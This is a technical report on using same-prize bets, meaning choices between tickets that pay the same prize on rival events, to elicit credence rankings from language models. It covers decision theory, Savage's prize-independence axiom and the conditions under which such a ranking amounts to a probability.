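# Same-prize bets on rival events as a test of what language models find more likely

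## What the method asks, and the problem it is meant to solve

A same-prize bet is a way to find out which of two events someone thinks more likely, without asking for a number. For example, if teams A and B are both still playing in a football tournament, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text) could be asked: "You may have one of two tickets. The first pays $100 if team A wins the tournament and nothing otherwise. The second pays $100 if team B wins and nothing otherwise. Which do you take?" The model treats the team whose ticket it takes as more likely to win. If it has no preference, it treats the two teams as about equally likely to win.

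If a model picks a ticket that pays $100 if A happens over one that pays $100 if B happens, the choice shows only that it finds A more likely than B. The model might give A a 60% chance and B 30%, or A 4% and B 3%. The choice is still useful because both tickets pay the same prize, so it should not matter how much the model cares about $100, as long as it would rather win than not. Many such choices together give a credence ranking, an order of events from more to less likely.

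No published study appears to run the whole procedure on a language model with natural events (real-world events such as tournaments and elections). There is a lot of related work, but most of it has the problem that same-prize bets are meant to avoid.

### Credence, utility and the value of a bet

An event is something that will either happen or not, such as "A wins the tournament". A credence is a degree of belief that an event will happen, from 0 (certain it won't) to 1 (certain it will). A bet pays one thing if an event happens and another if it doesn't.

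Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to whoever is choosing. It need not rise in proportion to money. For most people, a second $100 is worth a little less than the first, and a second million dollars is worth much less than the first million.

Expected utility puts these together. If *c* is the credence in the event and *u* the utility, then

expected utility of a bet = *c* × *u*(what it pays on a win) + (1 − *c*) × *u*(what it pays on a loss).

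Standard decision theory tells the chooser to take the option with the highest expected utility. That formula multiplies belief by value, so an observer who sees only the choices can't separate the two. Experimenters who work with people usually address this by assuming something about values, such as that people want more money, and then paying real money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, argue that this approach is much weaker for a language model, because any specific utility is a strong assumption that is hard to justify, and it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation.

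### The usual ways to read a model's confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the common techniques for measuring a model's confidence into three groups. The simplest is to ask the model, "How likely is it that A wins?" The number it gives is a stated probability. The second is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, so that 95 identical answers out of 100 are taken as a confidence of about 95%. The third uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can, for example, ask the model to judge a statement "True or False" and take the probability of "True" as its confidence in the statement.

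Keeling and Street find fault with all of them. A credence is in a proposition, but token probabilities are assigned to words. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same thing, "perhaps" expresses an attitude that is neither yes nor no, and rewording the question without changing its meaning can change the numbers. Counts of answers depend on settings that the user picks, such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the program draws from them. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 and "No" has 0.25 at temperature 1. The same model, with the same beliefs, gives "Yes" 0.90 at temperature 0.5 and 0.63 at temperature 2. "Yes" stays ahead of "No" at every temperature, which is one small reason to prefer an order to a number. Keeling and Street suggest temperature 1 as the natural setting, but they still see no established mechanism that would make the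 spread of answers track a credence.

Stated probabilities come from the same random draw, so any single one is partly luck. They can also contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of logically related events built from stock returns, then computed the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and coherent probabilities never allow one. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold.

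The three readings also don't always agree. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) used all three to compare confidence with and without different kinds of added evidence. When the added evidence was irrelevant, the change in token-probability confidence was statistically significant (p = 0.012), the change in stated confidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), and the change in sampled confidence was far from significant (p = 0.366).

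*Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) already avoids asking for a number. It has a model compare two questions, along with its own answers, and pick the one it is more confident it answered correctly. The argument is that a model may find it easier to judge which answer it is more sure of than to distinguish 85% confidence from 90%. This is similar to a same-prize bet, but there is no prize, and the only events compared are the model's own answers being right.

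### Why prices and stakes mix belief with the value of money

An economist would be inclined to distrust what the model says and look at what it would pay. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that A wins, and its utility is the square root of the money it receives. We offer it a ticket that pays 100 if A wins and nothing otherwise, and ask what sure amount would be just as good.

- The utility of 100 is 10, and the utility of 0 is 0.
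- The expected utility of the ticket is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
- The sure amount with a utility of 6 is 36.

So the honest price is 36. A naive reader who divides the price by the prize concludes that the model's credence in A winning is 0.36, which would make A more likely to lose than win. A smaller prize does not reduce the error, since a ticket that pays 1 is worth a sure 0.36. The ticket on "A does not win" has a price of 16, so the naive reader now has two probabilities that sum to 0.52 and will probably conclude that the model is incoherent, although its actual credences, 0.6 and 0.4, sum to 1.

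The price of 36 fits equally well both a model with a credence of 0.6 and square-root utility and a model with a credence of 0.36 that values money in proportion to its amount. Reading the price more carefully cannot show which credence the model has.

The square root is a plausible choice. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a series of lottery choices and fitted prospect theory to the results. Prospect theory is an account of human choice in which the value of a gain is the amount raised to some power (0.5 is the square root). Among the five models with an acceptable fit, the power ran from about 0.43 to 0.60. In the example above, with the same credence of 0.6, Gemini-2.5-Flash's power of 0.495 gives a price of about 36, GPT-5-Mini's 0.447 gives about 32, and Qwen2.5-32B's 0.598 gives about 43. These figures are rough, because even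 the acceptable fits were weak, the calculation here leaves out the distortion of probabilities that prospect theory also allows, and the two reasoning models were instructed not to calculate expected values. Still, they make it hard to assume that a model's utility is simply the amount of money.

Betting odds have the same problem as prices. For someone who cares only about the average number of points, a bet that gains two points if an event happens and loses one otherwise is worth taking whenever their credence is above one third. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) posed such bets alongside equivalent decisions worded differently, such as an instruction to act if the probability is above 33%. The weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before they would act when the choice was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be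 due to risk aversion, which a curved utility like the square root produces. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models, so for those models, with small bets in abstract points, reading credences directly from the odds may introduce little error. But Smolin and Wilder could tell this only because they had a second measure of belief, a scale anchored to the model's stated probabilities. From the bets alone, they could not have told whether a model was averse to risk or thought the event unlikely.

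Stakes, meaning how much a model chooses to risk, are looser still. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, ran a pilot in which three models forecast whether six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition the forecasters also bet on every forecast. They began with 1,000,000 units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, and put between 1 and 100,000 coins on each forecast at even odds, so that a correct forecast won the stake and a wrong one lost it. The stakes turned out to carry real information:

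| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Forecast correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 and above | 170 | 98.8% |

That is useful as a rough sign of which forecasts to trust, and a bare yes or no would not have supplied it. It has problems as a measure of credence, because the same belief can lead to very different stakes. A forecaster that cares only about its average number of coins should put the maximum on its surest forecasts until the money runs out, and a single coin on everything else. A more cautious one, whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth, would stake a share of 2*c* − 1 of that wealth on a lone even-odds bet, where *c* is its credence. With a credence of 0.52, it would stake 40,000 coins out of a million, or 80,000 once its wealth has doubled.

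In the pilot, wealth grew from 1.0 million coins to an average of 4.3 million by the start of the fourth and last round. Each round had 150 forecasts and total stakes could not exceed the bankroll, so the average stake could be at most about 6,700 coins in the first round and over four times that in the last. Accuracy rose over the same rounds, from 75.3% to 87.2%, as the forecasters learned which models were weak. Some of the pattern in the table may therefore come from late bets being larger and better informed. In the first round of one run, Qwen 3 Max Thinking staked one coin on each forecast and got 70% of them right, though its credences can hardly have been the same for all 150.

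The choice between "correct" and "incorrect" in each bet comes close to the method of this report. Whatever the stake, both answers win or lose the same number of coins, so the choice is in effect a same-prize bet on an event and its opposite. It shows whether the credence is above or below one half. The size of the stake, however, also depends on how the bettor values coins.

Keeping the prizes equal does not remove every effect of payoffs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) first asked six small models for a probability from the evidence alone. When they presented the same evidence with a penalty for each kind of mistake, the probabilities shifted. If mentioning a prize can change a model's belief, a same-prize bet measures the changed belief. Ambiguity, where the chances are unknown, can also distort a choice between equal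 prizes, as a later section explains.

### What it means to say that a model has a credence

The claim that a model has a credence of 0.6 in A's victory can be read in two ways. On the literal reading, the credence is a real state inside the system that, together with its utilities, causes its behaviour. Keeling and Street hold that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean this, and they look for evidence that such states exist. A model that navigates a simulated room by text commands might do so because it has degrees of belief about the room, but it might also be exploiting statistical patterns in language. Researchers can train a second, smaller network to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. This network does better than chance, but that doesn't establish that the activity is a belief, let alone one that comes in degrees. Keeling and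 Street conclude that credences in language models are plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive. On the other reading, a credence is a summary of behaviour. The model's choices fit a pattern that the number 0.6 describes, and the number helps to predict what it will choose next. Economists have long used the word this way. They rely on theorems showing that choices satisfy certain conditions exactly when some probability and some utility would produce them, and Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to test language models on the same basis.

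Same-prize bets need only the second reading. The method takes a model's choices as input and produces a ranking, which may or may not be consistent, without depending on what goes on inside the model. It would still fail if the choices followed no stable pattern, because there would be nothing to summarise and the ranking would only reflect which questions happened to be asked.

For capable models, that worry now looks smaller than it did in 2024. Smolin and Wilder put 16 different prompts to each of nine models about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For the strongest models it could, and the predictions put two cases with different outcomes in the right order 80 to 95% of the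 time. One stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred number's predictive performance. For weak models the predictions were much worse. None of the 16 prompts was a same-prize bet between two separate events, so the study is evidence that there is something to rank, but it doesn't show how well such bets would rank it.

They also found that a credence may belong to a particular line of reasoning rather than to the model as a whole. When they let two models reason aloud about a case several times and then asked for probabilities along each line of reasoning, typically about half of the variation in the answers came from which line the model had taken. The same model can therefore have different credences about the same tournament in two conversations, and a ranking that pools choices from many conversations describes an average over them.

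## Why the value of the prize drops out

The model with square-root utility set a price of 36, which didn't reveal its credence of 0.6. But when it chooses between two tickets that pay the same prize, we can tell which event it finds more likely. Its utility affects the value of both tickets in the same way, so it can't change which one is better.

### The derivation

Write P(A) for the model's credence in A. A bet on A pays *x* if A happens and *y* if it doesn't, and the model would rather have *x* than *y*. (In the football example, *x* is $100 and *y* is nothing.) The expected utility of the bet is

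P(A) × *u*(*x*) + [1 − P(A)] × *u*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + P(A) × [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)].

On the right-hand side, the chooser has *u*(*y*) whatever happens, plus a chance P(A) of the step up from *y* to *x*. The bet on B has the same form, with P(B) in place of P(A). Subtract the second from the first, and the lone *u*(*y*) disappears:

bet on A − bet on B = [P(A) − P(B)] × [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)].

The second bracket is positive because *x* is better than *y*. The difference therefore has the same sign as P(A) − P(B), so the bet on A is better exactly when the model finds A more likely. For example, with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B and a prize of $100, the ticket on A is worth more under three different utilities. With square-root utility, the two tickets are worth 6 and 3. If utility equals the amount of money, they are worth 60 and 30. If $100 has a utility of only 0.01, they are worth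 0.006 and 0.003.

The argument also holds when A and B can both happen, as when A is "team A reaches the semi-finals" and B is "team B reaches the semi-finals".

| What happens | Ticket on A | Ticket on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both teams get there | $100 | $100 |
| Only team A does | $100 | nothing |
| Only team B does | nothing | $100 |
| Neither does | nothing | nothing |

The tickets differ only in the two middle rows. The chance that both A and B happen is part of both P(A) and P(B), so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. P(A) − P(B) therefore equals the chance of "only A" minus the chance of "only B".

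### What unequal prizes would do

Now suppose that the ticket on A pays 100 and the ticket on B pays 250, and that the model's credences are 0.5 in A and 0.35 in B. Two models with these same credences can choose differently:

| Utility of an amount | Ticket on A | Ticket on B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount to the power 0.5 | 5.00 | 5.53 | B |
| Amount to the power 0.25 | 1.58 | 1.39 | A |

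Both models find A more likely. An observer who sees the first model take the ticket on B can't tell whether it did so because it finds B likely or because the prize is larger. The choice switches from A to B when the power rises above about 0.39. The acceptable fits by Wang and colleagues were all above that, so models like those would bet on the event they find less likely.

We could correct for this if all models had about the same utility, but they don't seem to. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation. Every model was averse to risk, but to differing degrees, so models from different companies chose different portfolios from the same menu. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports choices between gambles and sure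 options. When the two had the same expected value, GPT-5-nano took the gamble 14% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 57% of the time, with five other models in between. Attitudes to risk show up so clearly in these experiments because neither used same-prize bets. If both tickets in the example above paid 100, A would have the higher expected utility under both utility functions.

### Distorted probabilities

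The derivation used expected utility, but people often don't choose that way. They tend to treat very small chances as larger than they are, and near-certainties as less certain. Prospect theory represents this with a weighting function *w*, which turns each credence into a decision weight. Researchers who fit the theory to language models, as in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), include a parameter for this weighting.

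A same-prize bet works in this case too. The bet on A is now worth *u*(*y*) + *w*(P(A)) × [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)], so the choice depends on whether *w*(P(A)) is larger than *w*(P(B)). As long as *w* always rises with credence, the more likely event gets the larger weight. For example, squaring heavily distorts credences of 0.6 and 0.3, turning them into weights of 0.36 and 0.09, but the bet on A is still better.

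The bet on the more likely event is still preferred if a losing ticket costs money. Prospect theory uses a separate weighting for losses and counts them more heavily than gains, but a higher credence in A still puts more weight on the gain and less on the loss, and both changes make the bet on A more attractive.

### What the derivation assumes

The test works only if the model prefers the prize *x* to *y*. If it were indifferent between them, its choices would carry no information, and if it preferred *y*, they would reverse the ranking. A questioner can check this by offering a choice between *x* and *y* with no event involved.

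There is some reason to question what it means for a language model to want a prize. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models produced no better output when an outcome they rated highly was at stake than when nothing was, even if the outcome was saving 1,000 human lives. That experiment measured effort, whereas a same-prize bet requires only a choice, so the result doesn't invalidate the method. But it suggests that we can't rely on a bigger prize to make a model think harder about which event is more likely.

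The prize also has to be worth the same whichever event delivers it. $100 is worth less after hyperinflation, so a model might decline a bet that pays $100 if hyperinflation happens, even if it thinks hyperinflation is more likely than the rival event. Ronayne, Veneziani and Zame (2022), in *Do Decision Makers Have Subjective Probabilities?*, cite Edi Karni's example of a leg injury that reverses someone's preference between a hike and a concert. Concert tickets would be a poor prize for testing how likely that person thinks an injury is. A model's hope that A happens doesn't affect the comparison if the value it places on A simply adds to the value of the prize, since that value then contributes the same amount to both bets.

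Finally, the model must weight the probabilities of both events in the same way. If it weights an election differently from a draw from an urn, perhaps because the chances are known for only one of them, it can prefer the bet on the event it finds less likely. A later section covers this case.

### Savage's axiom

Savage (1972) introduces the same-prize bet with two eggs in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A man has taken a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox and is about to open them. We offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that his breakfast doesn't depend on the outcome.

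Savage then points out that this assumes the man would pick the same egg for a different prize. He makes this assumption his fourth axiom, P4, or prize independence. Let *x* be better than *y*, and *x*′ better than *y*′. If a person does not prefer the bet on A to the bet on B when a win pays *x* and a loss pays *y*, then they do not prefer it when a win pays *x*′ and a loss pays *y*′.

In the derivation above, P4 needs no separate assumption because a new prize changes only the bracket with the utilities, and that bracket stays positive. Savage couldn't argue this way because he begins with choices alone and has to construct both credence and utility from them. Formenti (2026) recounts in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that Ramsey and de Finetti had earlier recovered credences from bets by making extra assumptions about utility. Savage instead defines "A is not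 more probable than B" by the choice between same-prize bets, and without P4 the definition might give one answer for a dollar and another for a penny. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, see P4 as one of the two key postulates that keep belief and value separate. The other is P3, by which outcomes rank in the same order whichever event has happened.

Savage thought it would be unreasonable for the man to change eggs because the prize had dropped from a dollar to a penny. But he recognized that the man might do so if he didn't bother to think carefully for a penny. To set this aside, Savage pretended that thinking takes no effort, though he admitted that this is far from true in complicated cases. A language model that reasons at greater length when the sums are larger could break P4 in the same way.

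Most prizes offered to a language model are hypothetical. Savage considers hypothetical questions just the right method for checking whether people's decisions are consistent, but a compromise between economy and rigour for describing their behaviour.

### Prize independence as a test for a language model

P4 can be tested directly. The model is offered a few dozen pairs of events, each several times with every prize, in fresh conversations. The prizes are $1, $100, $1,000,000, 100 points in a game with no other meaning, and $100 for a charity. The events and the rest of the wording stay fixed. If the model satisfies P4, the ticket it usually takes from each pair should be the same for every prize. It's important to run some pairs again with the same prize, to find out how often the majority choice changes by chance.

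*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) varies the kind of prize while keeping every gamble in tokens, a made-up currency. A short added passage explains what the final number of tokens will determine: extra GPU cores (computing hardware) for the recipient, stronger steering of the recipient towards helpful behaviour, or money at $10 a token. The study measured attitudes to risk by offering a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. The same passages would fit a same-prize bet without changing the tickets, though GPU cores would be a bad prize if one of the events were a chip shortage, because the shortage could change their value.

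No published study appears to have put this test to a language model. (A later section describes a related check by Yamin and colleagues, of stated probabilities under different scoring rules.) Evidence on the size of stakes comes from other tasks, and it suggests that P4 should be tested rather than assumed. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) had five models play cooperation games and multiplied all the payoffs by a constant. This amounts to a change of units with no consequence for anyone, yet it moved one model's rate of cooperation by as much as 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1. The five models' rates often moved in opposite directions, and much of the change came at payoffs so small that no human player would notice a difference in stakes. These games differ greatly from same-prize bets, since their payoffs vary between options. But if the bare numbers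 in a prompt affect a model's choices, they may do so here too, so a test should include very small prizes as well as very large ones.

If changing the prize reverses some of the model's choices, the pattern of reversals can help explain why. If nearly every choice reverses under one prize, the model probably prefers not to receive that prize. If only choices involving events related to the prize reverse, the prize is worth more in some events than in others. Reversals are more serious when they are scattered across unrelated pairs and occur more often than chance. In that case, either the prize is changing the model's beliefs, as penalties for mistakes did in the work of Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, or the model has no single ranking of events by likelihood, only a separate ranking for each prize.

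A model's bets must stay the same when the prize changes if they are to show which event it finds more likely, but this is far from sufficient. A model that always takes the first ticket listed will also pass this test, as will one that always bets on the more famous team.

### How people do on the test

Ronayne and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiments designed explicitly to test prize independence. Each person chose between boxes of 20 red and yellow balls and won a prize if a ball drawn from the chosen box was red. One half-open box showed three red balls and seven yellow ones and hid the other ten. Seven open boxes showed all their balls, with 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 14 of them red. Each choice was therefore a same-prize bet between an event with an unknown chance and one with a known chance, although neither was a natural event. Everyone compared the half-open box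 with each open box three times, for prizes of $1, $5 and $20. As the number of red balls in the open box rises, a sensible chooser switches at some point from the half-open box to the open one. By P4, the switch should come at the same number of red balls for all three prizes.

In the main experiment, 67% of the 1,200 people violated prize independence, meaning that their choice between the same boxes changed with the prize. Many participants were careless, and 458 made at least one choice that was certain to be worse, such as picking the open box with 2 red balls over a half-open box that visibly had 3. Among the 664 who took at least 30 seconds, made no such choice and switched exactly once for each prize, 47% still violated prize independence, as did 47% of a smaller group that the recruitment platform rated as especially reliable. In an easier version, which showed one pair of boxes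 at a time and listed the questions about the three prizes one below the other, 25 to 30% of attentive people still gave different answers for different prizes.

Ronayne and colleagues conclude that about half of their subjects do not have subjective probabilities, which may be too strong. Nobody faced the same prize twice, so the study did not measure how often people would have changed their switch point even if the prize had stayed the same. Suppose that each person is close to indifferent on one comparison, and takes the half-open box there 80% of the time whatever the prize. The chance that the three answers are not all alike is then 1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³, or 48%, even though the prize has no effect. The group results look rather like this, since violators moved up, down and back and forth in similar numbers, and the spread of switch points was almost the same at $20 as at $1. However, people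 could see all of their answers on one page and correct them, and the 25 to 30% violation rate in the easier version is hard to explain by slips.

The usual departures from expected utility don't explain the violations either. Ronayne and colleagues point out that a person with distorted decision weights still satisfies prize independence, for the reason given above, and so does a person described by most standard models of aversion to unknown chances. The one exception they discuss is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers.

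### Direction and strength

The prize in a same-prize bet doesn't affect which ticket a model favors, but it can affect how consistently the model chooses that ticket. If a model is asked the same question 100 times and takes the ticket on A 73 times, that count can depend on the prize.

The usual account of noisy choice is a logistic rule, in which the better option is more likely to be taken the further ahead it is. Put in terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of taking A divided by the chance of taking B), the rule for a same-prize bet is

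log-odds of taking A = λ × [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)] × [P(A) − P(B)],

where λ is a positive number for how decisive the chooser is. The utilities haven't cancelled. Take credences of 0.6 and 0.5, square-root utility and λ = 1:

| Prize | *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) | Log-odds | Choices for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| $100 | 10 | 1 | 73.1% |
| $10,000 | 100 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The credences are the same in every row. A $1 prize would also give 73.1% if the model were certain that A will happen and B won't. So the size of the majority for A doesn't show how much more likely the model finds A than B, and the model may find one more likely even when the count is even. It takes around 20 answers to distinguish 73.1% from an even split with reasonable confidence, and around 1,600 to distinguish 52.5% from one.

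Language models follow the logistic rule partly because of how their software draws tokens. Buchanan and Foster show that the standard way of drawing a token is mathematically identical to a logistic choice model from economics. The network gives each possible token a score, and the log-odds between "A" and "B" are the difference in their scores divided by the temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the noise vanishes and only the order of the scores matters. The rule also assumes that the scores rise in step with expected utility. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use the difference in utility to predict how often a model takes the safer lottery.

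If the rule holds, a larger prize should move every choice frequency further from 50% but never across it, so only a crossing counts as a violation of prize independence (P4). A model that bets on A 60% of the time for $1 and 90% of the time for $1,000 satisfies P4, while one that goes from 60% to 40% violates it. People behave roughly like this in other experiments. *Payoff scaling* reports that higher incentives reduce the variability of human behaviour more often than they shift its average.

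Under the logistic rule, larger stakes should make choices more orderly, but at least one model's choices became less orderly. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen made a series of choices about risk, and the researchers scored how closely a single utility function could explain them all, with 1 for a perfect fit. The score was 0.932 when they multiplied the stakes by 10, 0.899 at 100 times and 0.802 at 1,000 times. Removing the payment scheme altogether made only a small difference. These were not same-prize bets, but the results are evidence against trying to eliminate the noise by raising the prize.

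The frequencies may have another cause. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's credence can depend on the line of reasoning it happens to take. A model that reasons before it answers might therefore choose A 73% of the time because 73% of its lines of reasoning conclude that A is more likely. In that case, the prize's value would not affect how often the model chooses A. Varying the prize would help to tell the two explanations apart.

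Even with one fixed prize, the frequencies are a risky guide to the size of a credence gap. Under the logistic rule, twice the log-odds would mean twice the gap, since the prize is the same for both pairs. But Buchanan and Foster found that the strength of a model's preference between two investments could change when they moved an option to a different place in the menu or added a third option that was plainly worse. The order of preference stayed relatively stable, and these effects were visible only when the model was close to indifferent.

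## When a ranking of events amounts to a probability

Only some credence rankings can be summarised by giving every event a probability so that the more likely of any two events has the higher number.

Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, tried to say which orders of events a probability can fit. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, recounts that de Finetti returned to the question in 1949, after his friend George Polya argued that numbers should play little role in modelling belief. De Finetti listed a few simple conditions that an order must meet if a probability fits it. He conjectured that a probability fits any order of finitely many events that meets these conditions. The conjecture is false, but counterexamples need at least five possible outcomes.

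### De Finetti's axioms

Suppose that exactly one of several teams, a, b, c and so on, will win a tournament. An event is any set of these outcomes. For example, {a, b} is the event that a or b wins, and a ticket on it pays $100 if either of them does. Event X is at least as likely as event Y if the model takes the ticket on X or is indifferent between the two tickets. Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, list de Finetti's axioms for this relation. In terms of tickets, they are:

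1. Completeness: for any two tickets, such as those on {a, d} and {b}, the model prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if the model takes the ticket on a over the ticket on b, and b over c, it also takes a over c.
3. Nothing is less likely than the impossible event: no ticket is worse than one on a team that isn't in the tournament.
4. The sure event is more likely than the impossible one: a ticket that pays whoever wins is better than a ticket that never pays.
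5. Additivity: if the model takes the ticket on a over the ticket on b, it also takes {a, c} over {b, c}, and the other way round.

An order that satisfies all five axioms is a qualitative probability. The axioms about the impossible and the sure event are hard to object to, but the other three are stronger assumptions.

Completeness requires an opinion on every pair of events. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, says he has no view on whether copper is more likely to be above £2 a pound in 2025 than nickel is to be above £3. This differs from finding the two equally likely. If he did, lowering the copper threshold to £1.99 should make him favour copper, but it probably wouldn't. A forced choice can conceal a language model's lack of an opinion, because the model will name a ticket even if it has none.

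Transitivity can fail because a chooser can't detect small differences, as Dubois and Fargier (2012) point out in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*. Suppose a model has credences of 0.38, 0.36 and 0.26 in a, b and c, and ignores any difference below 0.11. It is indifferent between a and b, and between b and c, but it prefers a to c. Its choices violate transitivity even though its credences are sensible.

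Additivity makes the relation resemble a probability. Adding c to both sides raises both credences by the credence in c, and this shared part cancels, as it did with the semi-final tickets. In a three-horse race, an example from Pawitan and Lee, {a, c} is the event that b loses and {b, c} is the event that a loses. A model that prefers the bet on a to the bet on b must therefore prefer the bet against b to the bet against a. Additivity implies this complement test for any two events, however many outcomes there are.

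A model could rank the teams clearly by strength and still violate additivity. Suppose it ranks tickets only by the best team on each. It ranks b above c, but it ranks {a, b} and {a, c} equally because the favourite, a, is on both. It also ranks a ticket on a alone above a ticket on all the other teams together. Dubois and Fargier discuss orders of this kind, called comparative possibilities, which AI researchers use to represent what is normal or plausible. These orders are reasonable for some purposes, but in general no probability fits them.

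### An order that satisfies the axioms but has no probability

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted de Finetti's conjecture in 1959. Their counterexample has five outcomes, which here are five teams. The model makes four choices:

| Ticket taken | Ticket refused |
| --- | --- |
| {a, c} | {d} |
| {a, d} | {b, c} |
| {c, d} | {a, e} |
| {b, e} | {a, c, d} |

If a probability fits these choices, then, writing *a* for the probability that team a wins and so on,

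*d* < *a* + *c*
*b* + *c* < *a* + *d*
*a* + *e* < *c* + *d*
*a* + *c* + *d* < *b* + *e*.

No probability satisfies all four lines, because adding them gives 2*a* + *b* + 2*c* + 2*d* + *e* on both sides, and this number would have to be smaller than itself.

This is the version that van Eijck and Renne print, with some letters exchanged. Snow prints it with all four comparisons reversed. The following construction shows that either version works.

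It remains to show that an order with these four choices can satisfy the axioms. Give the teams 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 points, in order from a to e, and rank all 32 events by their total points. This order comes from a probability (divide the points by 24), so it satisfies every axiom. It has exactly nine ties, each between two events. Four of these are the pairs in the table:

| Tied events | Points each |
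| --- | --- |
| {d} and {a, c} | 6 |
| {b, c} and {a, d} | 7 |
| {a, e} and {c, d} | 11 |
| {b, e} and {a, c, d} | 12 |

The other five ties come from adding the same team or teams to both sides of one of these pairs. For example, adding b to {d} and {a, c} gives {b, d} and {a, b, c}, which total 8 points each.

We now break the tie in each of the four basic pairs by ranking the event whose ticket the model takes as more likely. We break each of the other five ties in the same direction as the basic pair it comes from. The order remains transitive, since at most two events share any total and events with different totals stay in their old order. It also remains additive, because adding the same team to both sides never changes the difference in points, and where that difference is zero we have broken the ties in the same direction. The finished order satisfies all five axioms and contains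 the four choices that no probability fits. Breaking every tie in the opposite direction gives Snow's version.

Snow's analysis also helps to explain what additivity misses. The four choices imply an order of the gaps between events:

- Team a alone is smaller than the lead of {c, d} over e.
- The lead of {c, d} over e is smaller than the lead of b over a.
- The lead of b over a is smaller than the lead of d over c.
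- The lead of d over c is smaller than team a alone.

So a would have to be smaller than itself. Additivity applies only to comparisons between events, not between these leads, so it doesn't rule out the circle. Snow shows that requiring the leads to have a transitive order would exclude the example.

The model's choices are also odd as a set of bets, because the four tickets it took pay the same in total as the four it refused, whichever team wins. Two tickets in each set pay out if team a, c or d wins, and one in each set pays out if b or e wins. Yet the model preferred every ticket it took to the one it refused. Snow regards this as less dramatic than a Dutch book, since the model hasn't lost any money. It would lose money if it were willing to pay a cent for each of the four exchanges.

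Someone testing a language model needn't worry about this with fewer than five outcomes, because every order that satisfies the axioms then matches some probability, as *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes. With five, some orders match none, but every order has a probability that comes close, in that it never reverses the ranking of two events and at worst makes them equal when the order doesn't. With six, some orders don't have even that. In the five-team example, the points above give such a close probability, so the order and the points disagree only about events that the points make equally likely. A model's choices are least reliable on such near-ties, and a few repetitions of each question would probably not show whether it really had these four preferences.

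### Scott's condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the condition that de Finetti's list lacks, and Scott gave it a simpler form in 1964. Take two lists of events, X₁ to Xₘ and Y₁ to Yₘ. The same event may appear more than once. Suppose that

- every outcome belongs to as many of the X's as of the Y's, and
- each Xᵢ is no more likely than the corresponding Yᵢ.

Then each Yᵢ must also be no more likely than its Xᵢ, so the events in every pair are equally likely. Suppose a complete ranking of finitely many events puts no event below the impossible event and puts the sure event above it. Some probability gives the same ranking exactly when the ranking satisfies this condition for lists of every length.

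The condition is necessary. If a probability fits the ranking, the probabilities of the X's and the Y's have the same total, because each outcome belongs to as many X's as Y's. Each Xᵢ is at most as probable as its Yᵢ. If any Xᵢ were less probable, the X's would have a smaller total, so each Xᵢ must be exactly as probable as its Yᵢ.

For the other direction, we treat each comparison as an inequality between sums of unknown probabilities, as in the example. By a standard result about linear inequalities, if a finite set of them has no solution, we can multiply some of them by positive whole numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. Multiplying an inequality by three is the same as putting its pair of events on the lists three times. So whenever no probability fits the comparisons, there are two lists that violate Scott's condition.

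Transitivity and additivity are both special cases. If a model violates transitivity by taking a over b, b over c and c over a, the three tickets it takes are the same as the three it refuses. If it violates additivity by taking a over b but {b, c} over {a, c}, the tickets it takes contain a, b and c once each, and so do the tickets it refuses.

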